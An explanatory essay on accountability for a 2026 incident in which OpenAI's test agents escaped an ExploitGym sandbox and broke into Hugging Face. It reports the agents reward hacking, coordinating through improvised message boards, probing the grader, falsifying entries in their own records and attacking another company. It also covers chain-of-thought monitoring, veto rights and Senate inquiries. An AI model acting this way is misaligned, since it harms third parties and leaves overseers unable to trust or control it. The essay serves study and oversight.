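# Who answers when an AI model causes harm: hearings, blame and the power to stop research

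## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the terms used to assign responsibility

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does serious damage, several bodies try to establish who was at fault and what has to change. Legislatures hold hearings, courts take up lawsuits, outside investigators publish findings, and the developer's own board reviews what its staff did. In 2026, much of this was prompted by a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability. In July they got out of their test environment, spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and copied private code and data. No person directed them, and OpenAI learned that the agents were its own a week after the attack ended.

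A model is a trained AI program, such as the one behind ChatGPT. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents in this case were working through an evaluation, which is a test of a model's abilities or behavior. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate programs from other systems. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full ability.

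### From the first signs to the admission

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it on Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI let agents install software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but others found the note, added their own and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which the sandbox should have prevented. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

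According to a longer technical report from OpenAI, agents gained administrator powers over the server on 26 June. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

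The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents collected passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, combined them with previously unknown software flaws, and used each system they entered to reach the next. Some accounts date the attack from 9 July. They follow Hugging Face's reconstruction, which counts an earlier stage when the agents worked through other parties' systems to reach a launching point. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes that passage of the reconstruction in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

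Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI system and admitted that it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about odd account activity in OpenAI's research systems set off an investigation, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same break-in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had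 carried out the break-in.

For four days, neither the victim nor the developer could have named the responsible company. Any hearing or lawsuit depends on someone first identifying that company, and here two security teams did so by comparing information about stolen credentials.

### Scale and harm

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the days around the attack, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face's replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 logged actions. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth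 hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of those actions achieved nothing.

In the successful attempts, according to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production processes that handle users' datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They also copied private test data into public datasets and used four accounts on four other online services without permission.

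The known damage was modest compared with the agents' reach. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a related test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, and its published software packages were clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. ETN's Finnish news report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* says that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told an audience in Helsinki in November that the agents had stolen no critical data.

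The word "critical" limits that claim. Source code and live production credentials are what a criminal intruder would hope to find, and Hugging Face had to replace the credentials, rebuild machines and advise its users to change their access tokens. The company's defences were also not the only reason the damage was limited. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, pointed out that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was a dry run, a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out. Forlini quoted this as Carreira's biggest takeaway. Agents with the same access that did not use this setting could have deleted a great deal.

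The cost of the July break-in is fairly small, and the argument since then has been mostly about the next incident. Attention has therefore shifted from compensating Hugging Face to whether OpenAI may continue this kind of research, and on what terms.

### A model that was never a product

OpenAI's first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal-only research prototype that it never meant to offer to anyone outside the company, although "pre-release" had suggested a product on its way to customers. Only a small number of staff worked with the prototype, which drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, in a version with reduced safeguards that customers could not buy. Another model that OpenAI did not plan to release was involved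 when agents took administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July.

The familiar controls on dangerous products apply at or after the point of sale. A regulator can demand tests before a release, require warnings, or order a recall. The main model involved was used only internally, so powers to block a launch or recall a product would not have stopped it, and withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers would have left the main model running. The effective steps were to end the evaluation and then the research on the main model, and OpenAI decided on its own to take both. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and halted all training and use of the model on 25 July.

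Whether OpenAI was at fault is a separate question from whether anyone else could have ordered those steps. A court might find a company careless but have no power over its laboratory, and a regulator might have the power to halt an experiment even if nobody had been careless.

### Architecture and organisation

Blame for a failure like this can fall on the technical system or on the company. "Architecture" here means the whole technical system: the model, how OpenAI trained it, the computers it ran on and the safeguards around it. In machine learning the word often means only the design of the neural network. "Organisation" means the people, rules, incentives and decisions of the company that built and ran the system. The unknown flaw in the software server was a fault of architecture, while the advice on 27 June that the run could continue was an act of the organisation.

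Many of the facts involve both architecture and decisions. OpenAI had software for chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misconduct in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but did not run it on these evaluations. The missing monitor is a gap in the architecture that resulted from a decision or the lack of one.

The distinction between faults in the architecture and faults in how people run it is more useful for a trained model than for a bridge or a payroll program, where it nearly disappears because people choose every part of the architecture. People also choose a model's architecture, but training produces behaviour that nobody specified, and no engineer at OpenAI wrote an instruction to build a message board. More importantly, the two kinds of fault need different repairs. A company can patch a server in an afternoon without changing the habits that let a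 run continue after an alert, or rewrite every procedure and still have a model that cheats on tests. Anyone who says what must change after an incident has taken a view, stated or not, on which kind of fault was involved.

### Three senses of accountability

People who want OpenAI held accountable want different things. Some want the company to give a truthful account to those entitled to one and take their questions. Some want it to pay compensation to whoever suffered the harm, or to pay a penalty. Others want to restrict what it can do, for instance by making it stop a line of research or get permission before resuming it.

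OpenAI explained a good deal in July and August, publishing a long technical report and letting outside researchers read the agents' transcripts, but it kept the decision about when to resume. In its lawsuit of 16 November, California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The injunction may be very hard on a rich company that could easily pay the penalties.

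Criminal punishment, civil claims for money and orders to stop also require different proof. Criminal punishment often depends on what the accused knew. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noted that hacking law concerns people who knowingly break into a system, and that OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face. Civil claims can often succeed on carelessness alone, and where strict liability applies, the defendant must pay even without having been careless. An order to stop can be based on the risk of future harm, before anyone has worked out who made the mistake.

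A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that AI agents cannot answer for what they do. A machine can at best give a causal history of its act, so the duty to justify the act has to pass to a human. The July agents make this a slightly harder case because they wrote down their reasoning as they went. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized," and the attack went ahead. But such a transcript is still only evidence. It cannot compensate Hugging Face or take questions from a senator, and an agent has nothing to lose in the way that a company or an employee does.

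### The problem of many hands

If the duty passes to humans, it has to fall on particular people, and identifying them is an old difficulty. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands in *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about government, but later extended the point to large organisations in general. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argued that so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

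The break-in fits the description closely. Somebody at OpenAI gave many agents the same login to the software server. A team saw the message board in May. The staff on call in June let the run continue, and the leaders who handled the outage in July did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered. Outside the company, the makers of the server software and Hugging Face had both unknowingly shipped flaws, strangers had left their passwords on the open internet, and ExploitGym included unsolvable tasks by mistake. If any one of these things had gone differently, the attack might have failed or stopped sooner, but none of them alone looks like the cause of a break-in by 700 agents.

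One response is to treat the company, rather than individuals, as the wrongdoer. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* sets out the case for this. Each person's share of the responsibility may be small because they contributed little, were under pressure from the system or understood little, and the shares may not add up to the wrong that the group did. Many philosophers therefore hold that a group of people can itself be an agent, separate from its members. *Uncovering the gap (2025)* applies similar reasoning to the "responsibility gap" that writers on AI often worry about, in which a machine does harm and no human had the knowledge or control that blame normally requires. The paper argues that this gap is an old problem, either the problem of many hands or the question of whether groups can be responsible, depending on how one understands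 the machine's agency.

Holding a company responsible as a whole works well enough for payment, because a court can order the company to pay without first finding the engineer at fault. It works less well for preventing the next incident. Saying that OpenAI as a whole should have stopped the run in June does not identify which employee should have done it, and the employee on call next time will need to know whether that job is theirs.

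### Five questions about a veto right

A veto right is a recognised power to stop or forbid a piece of work, held by someone other than the team doing it. It tackles the problem of many hands in advance, by making the decision to stop somebody's job. But companies and governments use similar words for very different powers, and five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who holds it? A safety team, a board, a regulator and a judge know different things and have different amounts to lose by saying stop.
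2. What work does it cover? A power over releases would have missed the main model in July. Training, testing and internal use are the parts to look for.
3. What triggers it? It may be a fixed event, such as a certain kind of alert, or the holder's own judgement.
4. Who can lift it? If the team that wants to carry on can restart the work by itself, the veto is closer to a delay.
5. What enforces it? The possibilities run from custom, through the threat of dismissal or a fine, to software that ends the run without asking.

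Under OpenAI's reforms of 26 August, the most severe monitoring alerts page staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI also now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success) and all evaluations that use tools. The requirement applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not the company plans to release it.

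The other answers are weaker. Research staff are among those who hold the power, so it is only partly independent of the people whose work it interrupts. OpenAI promised to clarify who approves a restart after a pause but did not name anyone. Enforcement depended on what the company expected of the staff it paged, while engineers were still building a system to end an evaluation when nobody answers. OpenAI is also free to change the procedure, because it is the company's own.

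## Two reports on the break-in: what they blamed on the models and what on OpenAI

Pressure on OpenAI to explain the break-in began within days of its announcement. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a company spokesperson promised a technical report once OpenAI had finished its review, but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour, and that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's own findings.

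OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team each published a report on 26 August. The reports are only a limited check on each other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and testing the claims in it was outside the terms of the investigation. OpenAI also drew on METR's work. OpenAI is therefore the only source on most questions about its own conduct.

The two reports give four kinds of cause: the way OpenAI trained the models, the test it set them, the safeguards it left out, and the decisions its staff made when warnings came in.

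### Training

In its shorter summary, OpenAI named four patterns of misalignment, where the models pursued goals or used methods that the company did not want. They were reward hacking (earning the reward or passing the test in a way the designers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to take on goals from other agents.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found many cases in which agents were rewarded for getting around a task's limits. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, which the site had no way to set. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there. Each reward made similar conduct more likely, and OpenAI measured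 a rise in this sort of probing during a training run that contributed to the main model.

The trouble often started with faulty training exercises. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it had no permission to reach. OpenAI did not mean to set an impossible task. The company says it trains models on such a scale, with so many small faults in the setup, that it cannot make sure every problem has a proper solution. As a result, some of the training rewarded models for finding improper solutions.

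Other traits were deliberate, as OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. When OpenAI wants agents to cooperate, it normally gives them a tool for talking to one another. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool left each other notes anyway, and OpenAI believes they were carrying over what they had learned from permitted teamwork. The overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly level during the run, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

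This evidence shows that the conduct became more common as training went on, and that training rewarded it in particular cases. OpenAI reported no experiment in which it retrained a model without those cases to see whether the behaviour went away. It is suitably cautious in saying that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The reinforcement very likely did contribute, given how closely the July conduct resembles the training examples, but the size of the contribution is unknown.

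OpenAI is less convincing when it calls the break-in an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The unauthorised cooperation behind it evidently did not need unusual circumstances, though the attack on another company may have. Agents had built a message board in May. After engineers wiped the server in early July, agents had a new board within three days. According to METR, the agent that started the busiest July board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR's team that these models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

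### The test

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

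METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI's figure is 22%, but it measures something different. OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a task that was impossible through the specified flaw could still have a correct answer on record.

Impossible tasks alone were probably not enough to cause the break-in. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board, and it had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can get. METR also points to the number of agents. People at OpenAI chose this number as well as the budgets, and they launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, some with enough budget to run for days. A stuck agent with little budget left soon stops, but many of the stuck agents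 here had days to look for another way and a shared server where they could find each other.

The instructions were a further problem because they told agents that using any route other than the specified flaw would count as failure. Within hours of finding one another, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task in the test, but they did not submit it because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had never built that check into its version of the test, so the agents could have had a perfect score on 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face.

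The two reports differ most on the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. It took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI model label their reasons. The model labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and concedes that the two motives are hard to separate. But OpenAI comes close to METR's view in its own summary, where it acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

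The disagreement affects what needs fixing. Guarding the answers better makes sense if the agents wanted the answers, but if they wanted to deceive the grader, they would have kept looking for information about it however well Hugging Face guarded its datasets. Accurate instructions about the grading might have done more to prevent the break-in, although OpenAI would then have had many agents cheating on a test.

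The agents also had no obvious way to stop. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. It found between three and six, and none of them followed through. Some had reasoned that there was nobody to tell. Another agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

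### The safeguards that OpenAI left out

OpenAI's customers get several protections that the July agents lacked. Classifiers block requests for dangerous hacking. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions, tells the model to stay within bounds. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. The July evaluations also ran without OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors.

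The classifiers were left off for a good reason. They are meant to block hacking, so a test of hacking ability cannot run while they are working. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. That is no doubt true, but they would also flag any honest attempt at the test, so we learn very little about the break-in from it.

OpenAI could have monitored the agents while measuring their maximum ability, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff does not stop the agent from showing what it can do. The company already ran such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. Its only explanation for leaving these agents unmonitored is that its monitoring work had historically concentrated on coding rather than research.

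OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the server software knew about. It is harder to blame a company for not patching an unknown flaw than for an arrangement in which a single flaw is enough, particularly when the programs inside are there to find flaws. Many research workloads shared one login to a server that could reach the internet. OpenAI later drew the same lesson, writing that each security goal needs several independent controls and that none of them should be assumed to be fully robust.

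### What staff knew and decided

Staff had relevant information on at least three occasions before the attack, and each time the work went on.

The first was in late May, when a team noticed the message board and the agents' internet access. OpenAI did not explain what the team did about it.

The second was the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. By then, responders had worked out that agents were using the server both to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The agents kept using their administrator powers for another week. OpenAI gave no reasons for the advice.

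The last occasion was the restart on 7 July. Two days earlier, responders had discovered that agents had administrator control of the server. They blocked the routes they knew about, withdrew the shared login from new workloads and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified only eight days before. They correctly treated the outage as a security flaw, but cleared the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The company then put the same kind of agents to work on the same test.

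OpenAI's two accounts of these warnings differ slightly. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary, published the same day, says they "should have", which admits a failure. The summary also lists weaknesses in responding to and escalating early signs among the causes of the incident. The technical report explains what went wrong in training with charts and worked examples, but it covers OpenAI's decisions in a few sentences and says the company is still reviewing its processes.

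The staff have some defence. OpenAI argues that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of security or safety incident, so it was unclear which specialists should deal with it. In June, responders saw agents hacking during a hacking test, which might not have seemed alarming. The defence is weaker for May, because a sandbox without internet access has plainly failed if an agent gets online, whichever team is responsible.

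### OpenAI's counterfactual tests

After the incident, OpenAI tried to find out whether its existing tools would have prevented it. It reports that if the chain-of-thought monitors it was using by late August had been running in July, they would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI had improved these monitors since July, using what it had learned from the investigation to make them better at detecting this type of behaviour. A detector adjusted after one event will naturally do well on that event, so we cannot infer from the result how well it would do on the next one.

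Still, I see little reason to doubt the basic claim, because the agents were not at all discreet. One reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" in its written reasoning. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, readers discussed the METR investigation under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One commenter expected that monitoring would have caught this incident but doubted that it would cope with future ones, since a single employee might have to handle alerts, mostly false alarms, from thousands of agents.

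Paging staff also only helps if they act on the alert. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and found the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI's claim about July therefore assumes that the people it paged would have made a better decision than their colleagues did two weeks earlier.

For the second test, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the plain setup it uses for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the product settings.

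The hundredfold drop may be a best case, since OpenAI wrote that the rate "can drop" by this much, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates or name the model it tested, and by then it had cut off its own researchers' access to the main model. If a hundredfold cut applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would be left. Seven might still have been enough to start an attack, though with far less help, because one agent found and posted the working credentials with which the attack began.

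OpenAI presents both results as showing what its production safeguards can do, and they are reassuring for customers. But the monitoring system and instructions that OpenAI was using elsewhere would probably have made the break-in much less likely. If changing the prompt and software makes so much difference to how a model behaves, it is difficult to hold the model alone responsible for what it did without those safeguards.

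Both tests also concern software, not OpenAI's decision to restart its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Without that restart, there would have been no ExploitGym agents to attack Hugging Face on 11 July. Waiting would not have fixed the models, and the same thing might have happened in August, but the company would have had time to learn what its on-call staff already knew.

### Is a training fault the fault of the company?

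The habit of leaving notes for other agents could count as a fault of architecture, in the broad sense that includes training, or as a fault of organisation. It came out of training without any engineer asking for it, but managers could have caught it.

One argument for blaming architecture is that if every developer's training produces this behaviour, OpenAI's managers can hardly be its source. OpenAI notes that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models. METR had reached a similar view before the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping a sandbox or covering their tracks.

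The problem with this argument is that common faults are foreseeable. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for about a decade. It could not have predicted a message board made out of a software server, but it had good reason to expect that capable agents given impossible tasks would look for a way to cheat, and to monitor them for it.

I think it is better to assign blame by date than by category. In early May the habit was a fault of architecture, because it had arisen without anyone's intention or knowledge. By the end of May a team had seen it. The new research models continued training through May and June. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the main model trained while the message board and internet access were available, so it may have learned some of how to use them after staff had noticed the problem. From the end of May, OpenAI shares the blame, and its share grows with the alert in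 June and the restart in July.

This depends on how clear the warning was in May. OpenAI's training involves millions of attempts at tasks, so odd behaviour must be routine. A team that saw one agent leave a note could not tell from that alone that 1,200 were conspiring. Nobody has published a record of what the team saw or whom it told, so it is impossible to say whether its members were careless or had no reason to think the matter was serious. California's lawsuit makes a broader claim about the company's culture, which these two reports can neither establish nor rule out.

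None of the published accounts blames the design of the neural network. OpenAI describes the main model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes the difference between them to training. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the main model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Those shares depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched as well as on how badly each model behaves, and OpenAI did not release the figures needed to separate the two. It also removed some details of the main model's training from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. The published accounts make the network's design an unlikely cause, but no outsider has been able to examine it.

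### The terms of the outside investigation

Three people carried out the METR and Redwood investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. The team was originally due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they kept pointing out that their data was incomplete.

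The team was right to continue past the planned two days. At the end of the first visit it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit it received a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 and covered more than 90% of the activity on the main message board. It discovered only then that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own records, which it found in about 7% of the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public report would have lacked one of its most worrying findings.

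The investigators had more time, but their remit was no wider. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, and METR answered that it had, which puts some of the blame on a test that other people designed.

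METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Of the four groups of causes, it could therefore investigate only the test environment in any depth. On training, safeguards and staff decisions, readers have to rely on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI's lawyers had retained, validated key findings.

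The investigators could ask for data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model to see how it would behave under different conditions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response.

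Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and METR's team could not have read them in six days. It gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early analysis, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore portray the agents it studied too favorably, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its own analysis tools.

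I do not think this discredits the main findings. The messages exist, people read many of them, and the team could trace almost all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. The findings are weaker where they depend on an AI model's judgement about motive, as with the 60 to 30 split between agents interested in the grader and agents interested in solutions.

### The critics, and what METR would like to do next time

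Several readers on LessWrong were unhappy with these terms. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody outside OpenAI had investigated the agents' takeover of the company's own research computers. Another argued that a report over which the subject has so much control "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". This reader praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI, which could refuse to invite them again if it disliked what they wrote. The reader asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. They suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently serious incidents.

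METR's investigators write that their work depends on good relations with AI companies. They admit they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They add that OpenAI answered questions freely, supplied more data when asked, and set a good precedent.

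Without OpenAI's cooperation there would have been no outside account, and METR's report corrected the public picture on something as basic as what the agents were after. But the critics are also right that the incentives are a problem, and METR confirms it. An investigator who needs to be invited back is under pressure that one who can investigate without an invitation is not. That pressure can affect which questions get asked, even if every statement in the report is true.

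A more specific criticism is that METR lacked the records that would explain how the cooperation began. The team saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July, and in it the agent comes across a message board that others were already using. One commenter argued that METR should have insisted on the earlier records or withdrawn. This goes too far as a criticism of METR's work on the attack itself, because OpenAI told METR that the rebuilding had erased the old messages, and METR could follow the main July board from its first post. But the criticism is fair when it comes to why these models were so quick to cooperate. The explanation lies in what happened in May and June, and METR replied on the forum that root causes were out of scope.

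METR had asked for much more in its proposals for investigating such incidents, published the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that developers should keep systematic records of these incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

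This would require investigators to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see what difference it makes. OpenAI's account of how training contributed to the break-in does not include such a test. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was roughly of the narrower kind.

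The proposals would help a great deal in establishing what went wrong in training. They would help less in explaining the decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July, because the root causes METR has in mind are mostly causes of a model's behaviour. Interviews with staff could cover those decisions too, if the terms allowed it. Over three visits, METR's team spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data. Its remit did not include asking the on-call staff why they had let the run continue, and it had no power to make them answer.

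## The Senate inquiry into OpenAI

METR could not compel OpenAI's staff to explain their decisions, but committees of the United States Congress can. Although the Constitution does not mention congressional inquiries, the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel testimony, because it cannot legislate sensibly without information.

An inquiry usually starts with a letter asking for documents and answers. The recipient can ignore the letter, but the committee can then issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, though the full chamber has to vote to refer the case and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company. Committees can put witnesses under oath, and lying to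 a committee during an investigation is a crime even in an unsworn letter. An employee who fears prosecution may refuse to answer, but a company can't refuse on that ground.

A Senate committee can obtain an account of the break-in from OpenAI, but it cannot convict the company, award damages to Hugging Face or order a laboratory to stop a training run. If it finds evidence of a crime, it can refer that evidence to prosecutors, who may decline to act. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court stressed that Congress is neither a law enforcement agency nor a trial court, and the Constitution bars Congress from punishing a named person or company by statute. To halt a type of research, Congress would have to pass a general law, which the president could veto.

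### The letters

The first letter came from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 31 July. On 10 August, a group of House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent 23 questions and called for oversight hearings and a full investigation of OpenAI's culpability. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not compel answers or hearings.

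OpenAI replied to the second letter on 31 August. According to a follow-up from Casar (2026), the company pointed to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that were already public. Casar called the reply insufficient and said OpenAI had not disclosed how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told law enforcement about the break-in. Casar added that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, or said how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

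The pressure became bipartisan on 9 September, when Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Hawley had already demanded documents from AI companies in 2025, after a hearing with bereaved parents (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). This time he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and produce its records on rogue AI activity, Reuters reported. He also asked for internal communications and the reasons for the leadership's decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

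Hawley's main charge was against OpenAI itself, which he called "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the story. METR's assurance about redactions doesn't address this complaint, because it covers only METR's own report.

The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that OpenAI had already published a detailed timeline of its own failures. The useful remaining questions, which only OpenAI can answer, were who authorised restarting the evaluations in July and whom the team that saw the message board in May had told. The article also warned that a letter with a deadline is not a subpoena, and that such letters often produce documents that don't contain the answers.

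Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote separately on the same day and asked for answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) responded to evidence that the two August reports had left out. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks and may have impersonated its administrators. According to Blumenthal, the researchers also suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June and took steps to cut off access. If so, the company had another warning before it restarted the evaluations.

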